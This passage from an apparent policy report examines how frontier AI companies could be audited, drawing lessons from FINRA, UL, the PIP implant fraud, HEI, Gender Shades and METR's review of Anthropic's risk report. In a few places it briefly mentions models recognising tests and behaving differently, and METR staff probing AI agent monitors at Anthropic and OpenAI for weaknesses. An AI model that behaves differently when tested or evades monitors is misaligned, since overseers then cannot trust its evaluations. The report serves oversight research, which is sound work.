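At first, the body would develop its tests in consultation with the companies that have to pass them. Hassabis wants it to eventually write tests the companies have not seen, because a developer can tune a model to a familiar test. Given the KPMG case, unseen tests seem too important to leave for later. The review would also begin at most 30 days before release, too late to prevent any harm the model had already done inside the company.

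The plan quickly found supporters, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. According to Kahn, even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who has generally opposed regulating AI, preferred it to direct government regulation. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted that starting with voluntary rules was pragmatic, but he wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory and independent audits of companies' compliance. Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary had helped develop a White House version under the SEC, which is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body.

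The White House version then stalled. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had advised President Trump against the idea. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight.

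Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says that it would write the rules for pre-release tests, incident reports and the approval of outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers remain undefined. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself, and that the group expects the first round of assessments not to cover Meta and many developers of open models.

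This plan borrows FINRA's name more than its powers. FINRA can punish a broker because the law makes membership compulsory and the SEC backs it. If Anthropic disliked a ruling of the new authority, nothing announced so far would stop it from leaving. A company could also stay and press for easier standards, since three competitors would fund the body and set its rules. Critics quoted by 李 have the opposite worry, that the founders could use the standards to keep out rivals, especially developers of open models.

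The authority could affect auditors too. 李 reports that possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, though the companies may not have approached everyone on their list. METR has the relevant expertise, but it would be an obvious candidate for certification. Anyone from METR who became an adviser should have no part in deciding which auditors to certify.

The administration chose a looser arrangement. Six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House's accord on frontier AI on 29 September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as focused on independent audits and internal controls. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." American accountants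 also policed each other until 2002, and Arthur Andersen received a clean report under that system.

Even an exact copy of FINRA would fit AI badly in some respects. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. It says an AI body would soon produce such information and become a target for spies. Foreign governments may also hesitate to accept the judgements of a body funded by American companies. Kahn adds that a requirement to pass tests before selling in the United States would not cover a model that another country built for its army.

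The Council on Foreign Relations suggests funding the standards entirely from outside the industry and spending the companies' money on shared testing tools. This would improve the present plan because companies could hardly object to paying for tools they all need, and they would lose their financial influence over the people who decide what "safe" means.

### Underwriters Laboratories

The Chicago World's Fair of 1893 used electric light on a scale that few visitors had seen before, with a great deal of dangerous wiring. Fire insurers sent William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to examine it. The next year, Merrill opened a small laboratory with money from insurers, who wanted honest results because they paid for fire damage. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, from an old word for insurers.

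Manufacturers later took over the cost. A company now sends UL a sample of its product, and UL tests it against a published standard. If the sample passes, the company may put UL's mark on the product, and UL's inspectors visit the factory unannounced to check that the product hasn't changed. The testing business has been a listed company since 2024, although a nonprofit that writes safety standards holds most of the voting power.

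So UL uses the auditee-pays model, which creates a temptation to be lenient. Several things counteract this. Competing laboratories test against the same published standards, so a manufacturer gains less by shopping around. Laboratories that certify certain workplace equipment need recognition from a federal agency, which can withdraw it. Insurers, building inspectors and large shops also look for the laboratories' marks, and they would have little use for a mark that appeared on faulty goods.

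UL can write a standard quickly when a new product proves dangerous. In the winter of 2015–16, American safety officials received reports of 52 hoverboard fires in under three months. UL had a standard for the boards' electrical systems ready by February, and the officials announced that they would treat boards that did not meet it as defective. Makers and sellers recalled about half a million hoverboards that July.

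The marks' effect on fires is harder to measure. In September 2023 New York City began requiring electric bicycles on sale to meet UL's standards. Deaths in fires caused by lithium-ion batteries fell from 18 that year to 6 in 2024, but the number of fires rose slightly, from 268 to 277. The law may explain only part of the fall in deaths, because fewer of the fires started indoors, the city had also been warning people about charging, and many older bicycles remained in use.

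Companies have fooled UL as well. Federal Pacific Electric interfered with UL's tests of its circuit breakers, which are meant to cut the current before a wire overheats. In 1980 its new owner disclosed that the company had used deceptive practices to get UL's approval. By then builders had put the breakers into millions of American homes.

A hoverboard is much easier to certify than an AI model because each board off the production line should behave like the one tested in the laboratory. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and its developer can change it overnight. Small electrical fires are also common enough to show UL when a standard is too weak, but nobody can expect AI catastrophes to be that common. UL's method therefore suits narrow AI products with frequent, visible faults better than it suits frontier models.

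### The PIP breast implants

In Europe, a manufacturer of breast implants needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national government has approved to check products. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose and paid the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to act as its notified body.

From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for use in the body. According to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never examined PIP's business records, which could have shown how little approved silicone the company was buying, and never had an implant tested. PIP's founder admitted that staff hid the evidence before each visit.

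Surgeons noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often, and the French regulator stopped sales in 2010 after its inspectors found the industrial silicone. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants. A British expert group estimated in 2012 that 15% to 30% of PIP implants would rupture within ten years, compared with 10% to 14% for other brands, though it found no evidence that the silicone itself posed a long-term threat to health. A French court sent the founder to prison for fraud.

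TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and that the rules had required it to check only the company's quality system and design documents. The European court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. French courts nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent after years of contradictory rulings. European law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

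The PIP case is a warning against auditing an AI company mainly from its policies and procedures. A company could show an auditor an excellent process for testing models while its staff used a different, untested version. The comparison is weaker for detection, because a chemist could establish what was in an implant once someone suspected PIP, but no laboratory test can settle whether a model will behave well next year.

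### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s, American carmakers and the EPA distrusted each other's science on the health effects of exhaust fumes. In 1980 they created the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to do research that both could accept. Each side pays half of HEI's core budget, and neither has a seat on its board. The board's first chair was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor. One committee chooses the studies and a separate one reviews the results, which HEI publishes whether or not they suit the funders.

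Its most famous work concerned the Six Cities study, which Douglas Dockery and colleagues, mostly at Harvard, published in 1993. They had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, they found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. A larger study by the American Cancer Society found a similar pattern. When the EPA used this work to justify strict limits on fine particles in 1997, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality.

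Harvard and the Cancer Society instead let HEI organise a reanalysis. HEI appointed a panel of experts and picked a team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which had played no part in either study. The team received the confidential data and did three jobs:

- It compared a sample of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates. It found few errors, though some follow-up data from two of the cities were missing.
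- It repeated the calculations. With the missing data restored, the difference in death rates came to 28%, slightly more than Harvard had reported.
- It tried many other statistical methods and explanations. The link with fine particles held up, but it was stronger among less educated people, and sulphur dioxide also appeared to matter in the Cancer Society's data.

HEI published the results in 2000, and the limits stayed in place. Critics could no longer plausibly say that nobody outside Harvard had checked the numbers, but the reanalysis did not satisfy everyone. In 2018 the EPA, under new leadership, proposed to restrict its use of studies whose raw data were not public. A court threw out the final rule in 2021.

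AI has a similar dispute. METR has drawn conclusions about Anthropic from evidence that the company won't publish, and a committee of British MPs has asked to see that evidence. A panel accepted by both Anthropic and the committee could appoint a team to examine the evidence in confidence and publish its own conclusions. HEI cannot compel anyone, so a similar arrangement for AI would need no new law, though Anthropic would have to agree to it.

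HEI's balance of funders would be harder to reproduce. The EPA wanted cleaner air and the carmakers wanted cheaper cars, so each watched for bias in the other's favour. The American government and its AI companies share an interest in beating China, so if each provided half the money, there might be no funder who wanted to hear bad news. Insurers or foreign governments could provide some opposition. Speed is another problem, because the reanalysis took about three years and few AI models stay in use that long. HEI's approach would work better for questions that outlast a particular model, such as how far to trust tests that a model can recognise as tests.

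### What the successes and the failures share

In each successful case, somebody with power stood to lose if the checker was too lenient or wrong. Fire insurers paid when UL passed a dangerous lamp, nuclear operators feared that another operator's carelessness would close the whole industry, and the EPA had to defend its pollution limits in court. These parties could also act on the checker's findings. Rubio-Licht likewise argues that an AI company that fails an assessment should have to fix the model or keep it off the market.

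In these failures, the company being checked controlled what the checker saw. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming, KPMG knew which files its inspectors would open, and Federal Pacific interfered with the tests. The people who would suffer from a bad decision, such as patients with PIP implants, had no part in choosing the checker and no way to judge its work.

Who paid the auditor mattered less in these cases than the Gujarat case might suggest. Manufacturers paid both UL and TÜV Rheinland, and operators pay for INPO. The most likely explanation is that an auditor's dependence on its client does most harm when nothing else counteracts it. At PIP, the certifier had an incentive to please its client, and no insurer or rival checked its work. But these are famous cases, which makes them a poor sample. Dozens of lesser-known certification schemes may have failed or succeeded for other reasons.

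The proposed AI standards authority has little of what helped audit bodies succeed in other industries. No regulator backs it, few insurers cover the risks that worry its founders most, and a company that left would lose little except some goodwill. Only legislation or large customers could change most of this. The founders could fix one weakness themselves by agreeing before the launch that inspectors may arrive without notice and choose which records to open.

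## What universities could do

Academics have done valuable re-checking in other industries. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured pollution at factories in Gujarat, and a University of Ottawa team repeated the disputed air pollution studies for the Health Effects Institute. Both groups had other work, so they did not need to please the companies to make a living.

A university could re-check other auditors' results, invent and test methods, train auditors, audit AI products from outside, or host secure rooms for confidential material. Academics have the longest record in auditing from outside, because it requires only a customer account.

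### Gender Shades

In 2017 several companies sold software that guessed from a photograph whether someone was a man or a woman. Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested whether it worked equally well for people with lighter and darker skin. Two existing collections of test photographs were of little use for this, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin.

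For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point medical scale. They reported that products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified gender correctly 88% to 94% of the time overall, but misclassified 21% to 35% of the darker-skinned women and less than 1% of the lighter-skinned men.

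Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained this result. They looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and included people with both lighter and darker skin. All three products still did worst on darker-skinned women.

The three companies received the paper in December 2017 with their names removed, and the public learned the names in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies.

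| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

IBM had published a much lower error rate for its updated product, about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test. But IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. A customer who used every answer would have seen many more mistakes.

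### Did the audit cause the improvement?

The follow-up could not prove that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast as the others. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police forces used its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study, so the two were not a random sample. The three audited companies might have been planning better versions anyway.

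Still, the audit probably helped. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and Amazon's case later provided a rough second test. Amazon updated its product after the follow-up named it, and *Saving Face* (2020) then found a gap of only 0.5 percentage points between the groups that Amazon's software handled best and worst on this task. Clarifai, which neither earlier study had named, had a gap of 19.1 points. *Saving Face* used different photographs, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

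But the fixes were narrow. *Saving Face* found large gaps in the same companies' software on other tasks, and suggested that companies may repair only what an auditor has publicly tested. *Two-Face* (2021) reported that later audits of commercial face recognition still found disparities, and that their results varied over time. This is another reason for auditors to use tests the companies have not seen.

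*Gender Shades* is the best-known academic audit, and most others have had less effect. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) covers 341 academic papers on audits from 2018 to 2022, as well as audits by journalists, regulators and law firms. It concludes that only some AI audits lead to consequences such as a redesign, a recall or a new rule.

Outside tests are still useful for newer products. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), for example, measures gender and skin-tone bias in image generators from Google and OpenAI. But face classifiers suit outside testing because they do one task and the right answer is known for every photograph. Testers with an ordinary account can learn far less about whether a frontier model would sabotage its developer.

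### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT grade what AI companies tell the public. Their latest index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. A company earns a point for disclosing, for example, the size of its training data, the outsiders who tested its model for risks, or its policy on suing researchers who act in good faith.

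Two people scored each point separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company then saw its draft score and could correct it, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. The published criteria and right of reply give the index some of the features of an audit.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. AI21 Labs got 66, Anthropic 46, Amazon 39, Meta 31 and Mistral 18, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14 each. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024.

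Part of that fall came from tougher marking, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies also became more secretive. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

The companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, compared with 74% the year before. The index left out ten companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. One company that declined said its team was too busy. The academics could still score Anthropic and five others from public documents, but they could not require any company to answer questions.

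A high score shows that a company disclosed a lot, but it is little evidence that the company's models are safe. Eight of the 13 companies earned the point for describing how they protect their model weights from theft, but the index team did not test those protections by trying to steal the weights.

The team built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude to help search for documents, and Anthropic was one of the companies the agent researched. People also searched separately and reviewed everything the agent found, which is a sensible way to use an auditee's model. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight.

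### A prototype from Carnegie Mellon

Universities may be better placed to invent methods than to carry out full audits. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, notes that researchers can develop some tests without access to the model being tested. Much of the work on biological risk doesn't need a security clearance either. Grants to academics and other outsiders encourage experiments and let several teams repeat the same work, though public bodies then have less control over its quality.

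At Carnegie Mellon University, researchers have designed a method for examining an AI project from the first decision to use AI through to monitoring afterwards. As *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* explains, it has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage
- interview questions for everyone involved, from executives to the people the system affects
- a grid for grading both how the team worked and what resulted
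- a template for the final report.

The researchers tried it on two real systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents at a large private company, which had already withdrawn it. From interviews with four employees, the researchers learned that managers had wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and that the team had built "something that no one was asking for". The other was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, which was still in testing. Seven people answered questions about it, and one of its users complained that they had no concrete information about its effects.

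Testing the software alone would have missed these useful findings. But the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation, so they tried out the interviews more thoroughly than the grading of results. They also tested their own method, and nobody has yet checked whether a second team would give the same grades.

Six outside experts then heard a ten-minute presentation and answered questions. Most thought the method was sound, but one found it less suitable for general-purpose AI, the kind frontier companies sell. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party check. Two wanted assessors to keep working with the organisation and help it improve, which would be closer to consultancy than to an audit.

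### Are academics outside commercial incentives?

The American standards agency NIST and a university centre sponsored by PwC helped fund the Carnegie Mellon prototype. PwC, one of the largest accounting firms, could profit from a standard way of auditing AI. Its sponsorship doesn't make the method wrong, but it shows how hard it is to find academic work on AI with no commercial connection.

Such connections are common. In a 2021 study of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that more than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

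These figures count ties and do not show whether the ties changed anyone's conclusions. Medicine has better evidence on that. A 2017 Cochrane review of drug and device research found that industry-funded studies were about a third more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions. Part of the difference may arise because companies fund more promising products, but an AI auditor would be rash to assume that funding does not influence academics.

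The projects described above had several ties of their own:

- **Employment:** Gebru worked for Microsoft while auditing Microsoft's product, which made the fewest errors overall. The paper still reported that it got one in five darker-skinned women wrong.
- **New jobs:** Klyman, who helped lead the index, started a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and explain that the team had finalised the scores by then, that Klyman did no further work on the project, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. They give the date he started but not when he and Google began to talk.
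- **Joint research:** at a 2024 workshop that Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, helped to organise, an OpenAI manager mentioned the company's collaboration with Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models on evaluating models. Researchers from the same centre help to run the index, which scores OpenAI.
- **Donated computing:** five of the 13 companies in the index disclose that they give outside researchers free credits to use their models.

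None of these ties visibly softened the results. OpenAI lost 14 points in the 2025 index despite the collaboration, and Google lost six.

A company cannot have a tenured professor dismissed over a harsh report. But doctoral students do much of the work, and many hope to work for one of the companies they study. A university could let these students gather and analyse evidence but leave the conclusions to people who are not looking for work in the industry.

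A university also has interests that its researchers' disclosure forms would not cover. Stanford made $336 million from selling Google shares, which it received for licensing search technology to the company. An audit report should therefore list the university's shares in the auditee, large donations from it and contracts with it.

Governments can still put pressure on academics who are independent of companies. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion of research funding for Harvard after the university rejected its demands. A university that relied on federal money to audit AI could face similar pressure over a report that embarrassed the government.

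### Slow papers, open buildings and lawsuits

*Gender Shades* appeared about nine months after the product tests it reported. The 2025 transparency index took a year and was published in December, but it scored the companies' flagship models as of May, so a customer might have been using a different model by then. Academics can publish early results online, but checking the scores and giving companies a right of reply still take time. Delays matter less for work on methods, since a good way to detect whether a model recognises a test should outlast any one model.

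Protecting confidential material would be harder for universities. A typical computer science department has visitors, shared offices and students' own laptops, and it encourages people to talk about their work, so it would be a poor place to keep a copy of a frontier model's weights.

Some universities already handle secrets, though, by keeping them away from ordinary departments. The US Census Bureau runs secure rooms on university campuses, where approved researchers study confidential records about people and businesses. Officials check the results before anyone can take them out. Similar rooms could let academics from several universities read an AI company's test records or METR's unredacted report on Anthropic. For the most sensitive material, academics could work on the company's own computers, an option Thurnherr and colleagues suggest for developing tests.

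Academics who work without permission also risk legal trouble. Deborah Raji, who led the *Actionable Auditing* study, warned in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) that some companies had used civil suits and anti-hacking laws to stop outsiders from gathering data. In August 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy.

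Researchers in the United States now face somewhat less legal risk. In 2020, in a case brought by academics who wanted to test job websites for discrimination, a federal judge ruled that breaking a site's terms of use was not a crime under the main anti-hacking law. But a company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. Safe harbours would help, as would legal rights to data like those EU law gives some researchers. Raji proposed going further, with a national board to certify outside auditors and a regulator to obtain companies' data for them.

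Even with data and legal protection, few academics would have much reason to do routine checks. Journals prefer new findings, and a young researcher who spends two years confirming another auditor's results may have little to show a hiring committee. *Actionable Auditing* was publishable partly because re-testing the same products was unusual. A tenth re-test would be harder to publish, even though customers might need it just as much.

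### A separate audit centre

A university could deal with several of these problems by setting up an audit centre with its own board, budget and full-time staff. The centre would judge staff on the accuracy of their work, not on publications. It would refuse money from AI companies and their investors, and keep its confidential files off the university's network.

Carnegie Mellon already runs a similar institution for software. Its Software Engineering Institute, which the US Defense Department sponsors, must by law operate independently and without organisational conflicts of interest. The institute's CERT centre has handled reports of security flaws since 1988, routine work that academic careers seldom reward. *Gender Shades* followed a procedure similar to the one security researchers use, warning companies before naming them.

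An ordinary nonprofit could do some of the same work as such a centre, but the link to a university would be more than nominal. The university could lend the centre biologists, statisticians, lawyers and social scientists for a few weeks at a time, whereas a small nonprofit would struggle to employ them all. The centre could also train auditors as a teaching hospital trains doctors, by letting them work on real cases under supervision. Many would probably leave for better-paid jobs at AI companies, so it would make sense to pay for their training in return for a few years of audit work.

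Re-checking audits would be a good place for universities to start. In the earlier example of a pooled fund, repeating a fifth of the work on ten audits a year would take about 20 full-time specialists, which one or two universities could employ. A university centre that does this work should not also bid for the original audits, because it would then be judging its competitors and might hope to replace them.

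## What nonprofit organisations and foundations could do

Nonprofits already do much of the outside work that comes closest to auditing frontier AI companies. Many of the American ones are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which means they have no owners to take their profits and their donors can usually deduct gifts from their taxes. But these charities may charge fees and pay good salaries, so they can come to depend on the companies they examine, just as a business can. A nonprofit can also change its legal structure, as OpenAI did. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and now does its business through a company with shareholders.

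### Who does what

Some nonprofits test AI systems. METR measures what AI agents can do on their own and whether anyone would catch them misbehaving. Transluce builds tools for studying models. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025 SecureBio and its partners gave OpenAI's o3 model practical problems from virology laboratories, and it outscored 94% of the expert virologists who answered questions in their own specialities.

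Other groups work on the rules for testers. The think tank AVERI promotes frontier AI auditing, and the AI Evaluator Forum publishes the AEF-1 standard, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt. The Forum's members are therefore writing rules for themselves, which is reasonable at the start but a poor basis for deciding who should get a licence.

The Independent AI Evaluation Foundation studies how independent verification organisations (IVOs) should work. The four foundation researchers who wrote the November 2026 paper on IVOs also work elsewhere. Kalkar and colleagues list two at Humane Intelligence PBC and two at the firm Civitaas Insights. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company with a stated public purpose that can still make money for its shareholders. If the foundation helped to approve auditors, these researchers should have no say over their own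 firms or those firms' competitors.

Digital rights, consumer and civil rights groups speak for people affected by AI systems. They rarely get access to frontier AI companies, but they can influence which harms an auditor looks for.

### METR and AVERI

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Some people thought METR was already an auditor, so *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR has since reviewed companies' risk reports, which is much closer to auditing and oversight.

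*Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in Impala's nonprofit database, gives METR's finances for 2025. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Fortune reported AVERI's finances at its launch in January 2026.

| | METR | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(3) charity |
| Money | Operating budget of $8.2 million and revenue of $13.6 million in 2025 | $7.5 million raised towards $13 million for two years |
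| Staff | About 35 | Seven at launch, with funds sought for 14 |
| Donors include | The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Pew | Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the AI Underwriting Company |
| Cash from AI companies | No | No |
| Free use of companies' models | Yes | Yes |
| Gifts from AI companies' employees | No | Yes, but not from executives |

METR's best-known research measures AI models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years, and by November 2026 it estimated that they had recently been doubling about every 3.6 months. METR has also tested companies' defences. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to get past the systems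 that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and had found several new weaknesses. In October it reported similar results from OpenAI, where someone from Redwood Research had helped.

AVERI's main product so far is *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper that proposed the AI Assurance Levels. AVERI's founder, Brundage, also describes BenchRisk, a tool for judging how far an AI test can be trusted. An auditor could use it on a company's private tests and vouch for their quality without revealing the questions.

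AVERI accepts free use of models from frontier developers but no money, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Some of its donors have a stake in auditing. The AI Underwriting Company insures AI products and writes standards that auditors could check, and Fathom campaigns for IVOs. The founder of Halcyon Futures, another donor, sits on AVERI's small board. These ties are not improper, and no donor provides a majority of the money, but AVERI should probably not also decide which auditors are good enough for insurers to rely on.

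### A review of Anthropic's risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on catastrophic risks from its models. One section covered the danger that an AI could do scientific research by itself, which might speed up AI development dangerously or help someone create a weapon. Anthropic claimed that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very low.

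METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not replace its entry-level researchers. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other sciences. The model did so well on most relevant tests that they could rule little out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

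Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, information about its follow-up conversations with staff, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring the pace of its research. METR found that Anthropic had relied on the survey more than the survey justified. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", which meant anything under 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, they could all have ticked that box, and the result would have looked unanimous and reassuring.

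The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the danger level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and a label above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not do so with employees who had given reassuring answers. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

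Anthropic reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR also objected that an AI could speed up research enormously without replacing the researchers, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction of the work. It added that Anthropic had given no real argument that AI research would be the first science at risk. METR thought that claim was probably true but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in fields such as biology.

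Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden the most useful finding, that the company had reached a sound conclusion from inadequate evidence.

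METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections in response to the review. Anthropic would say that one person had not directly answered, and would add the word "modest", which the survey had used, to its description of the software improvements. METR published its original review beside an updated one that reflected these corrections, so readers could see what the company had got wrong. The larger objections remained, and METR recommended that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording, and offer an answer such as "less than 1%".

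The review was also slow for such a fast-moving subject. METR started on 6 March and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

### Starting before the law does

Donors were able to fund METR before any law required companies to use an evaluator, whereas a regulator would have needed a law first and an ordinary investor would have wanted customers. METR's first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by the conference company TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), it would use the money to assess whether AI systems could act as autonomous agents, while RAND worked on misuse.

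Foundations have funded independent inspections before. In 1908 the Carnegie Foundation hired Abraham Flexner, a former headmaster, to inspect medical schools. He visited all 155 in the United States and Canada. His 1910 report described each one, including schools with filthy dissecting rooms and hardly any laboratories. Flexner had no legal authority, but many schools let him in because they hoped for Carnegie money. The number of American medical schools had already begun to fall, and by 1920 it was about half what it had been in 1904. State licensing boards and other large donors helped to enforce his standards.

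Foundations can also pay for work that no client would buy. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Although the tools have improved greatly since then, the trial showed that people can misjudge how much the tools help them, which gave METR a reason a year later to doubt what Anthropic's employees said in the survey. An AI company would have had little reason to commission that trial, and a customer could have read the results for free.

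### Money that lets an auditor offend

An auditor that must find new donors every year has to worry about whom it upsets. During its legal fight with Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, partly to find out who funded them. A small charity can spend a good part of its budget responding to a subpoena, and its donors may move to less controversial work.

An endowment would help. A fund that spends 4% a year would need $205 million to cover METR's 2025 operating budget indefinitely. The $71 million METR has raised would provide less than $3 million a year if invested this way. It would last more than eight years if METR spent it at the 2025 rate, but METR is using it to expand. The money could still fund METR for years, which gives it a good deal of freedom.

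The terms of a grant matter as much as its size. A foundation could commit funding to an audit institution for ten years, give up any right to withdraw it because of what the auditors find, and agree not to see reports before the public does. It should also accept that some reports will embarrass people it knows.

Foundations could also fund checks on the auditors. Nobody routinely pays a second team to check METR's reviews. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would be cheap by the field's standards, and a foundation that does not fund METR would be the best one to pay for it. The same foundation could also pay to test whether evaluators, including those it favours, find deliberately planted faults.

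### Large for a charity, small for the job

These sums are large for charities but tiny for AI companies. METR's revenue in 2025 was about 7% of the minimum of $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in its evaluation arrangement with Accenture. The company in the earlier levy example, which spends $60 billion a year on AI infrastructure, spends $71 million in about ten hours.

More worryingly, METR's $71 million would pay for only about seven months of the audits in that example, even if METR spent it on nothing else. Ten full audits a year with re-checks cost $120 million there.

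Salaries are the main reason the money goes so quickly. Barnes, who founded METR, explains that it competes directly with frontier AI companies for staff. AVERI's fundraising target works out at about $460,000 a year per staff member, including overheads. Philanthropy can pay for the first good audits and for finding out how to do them. Auditing every frontier company every year will require a steadier source of money, such as a pooled fund.

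### The same few donors

METR lists many fairly varied supporters, including old foundations such as Pew and Packard, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. No source provided half or more of its revenue in 2025.

Several organisations in the field share funders, though. Coefficient Giving supports AVERI, and Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that it also gave Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, $22.7 million in October 2026, on top of about $12 million since March 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also support METR. Geoff Ralston,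 a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has given to both METR and AVERI.

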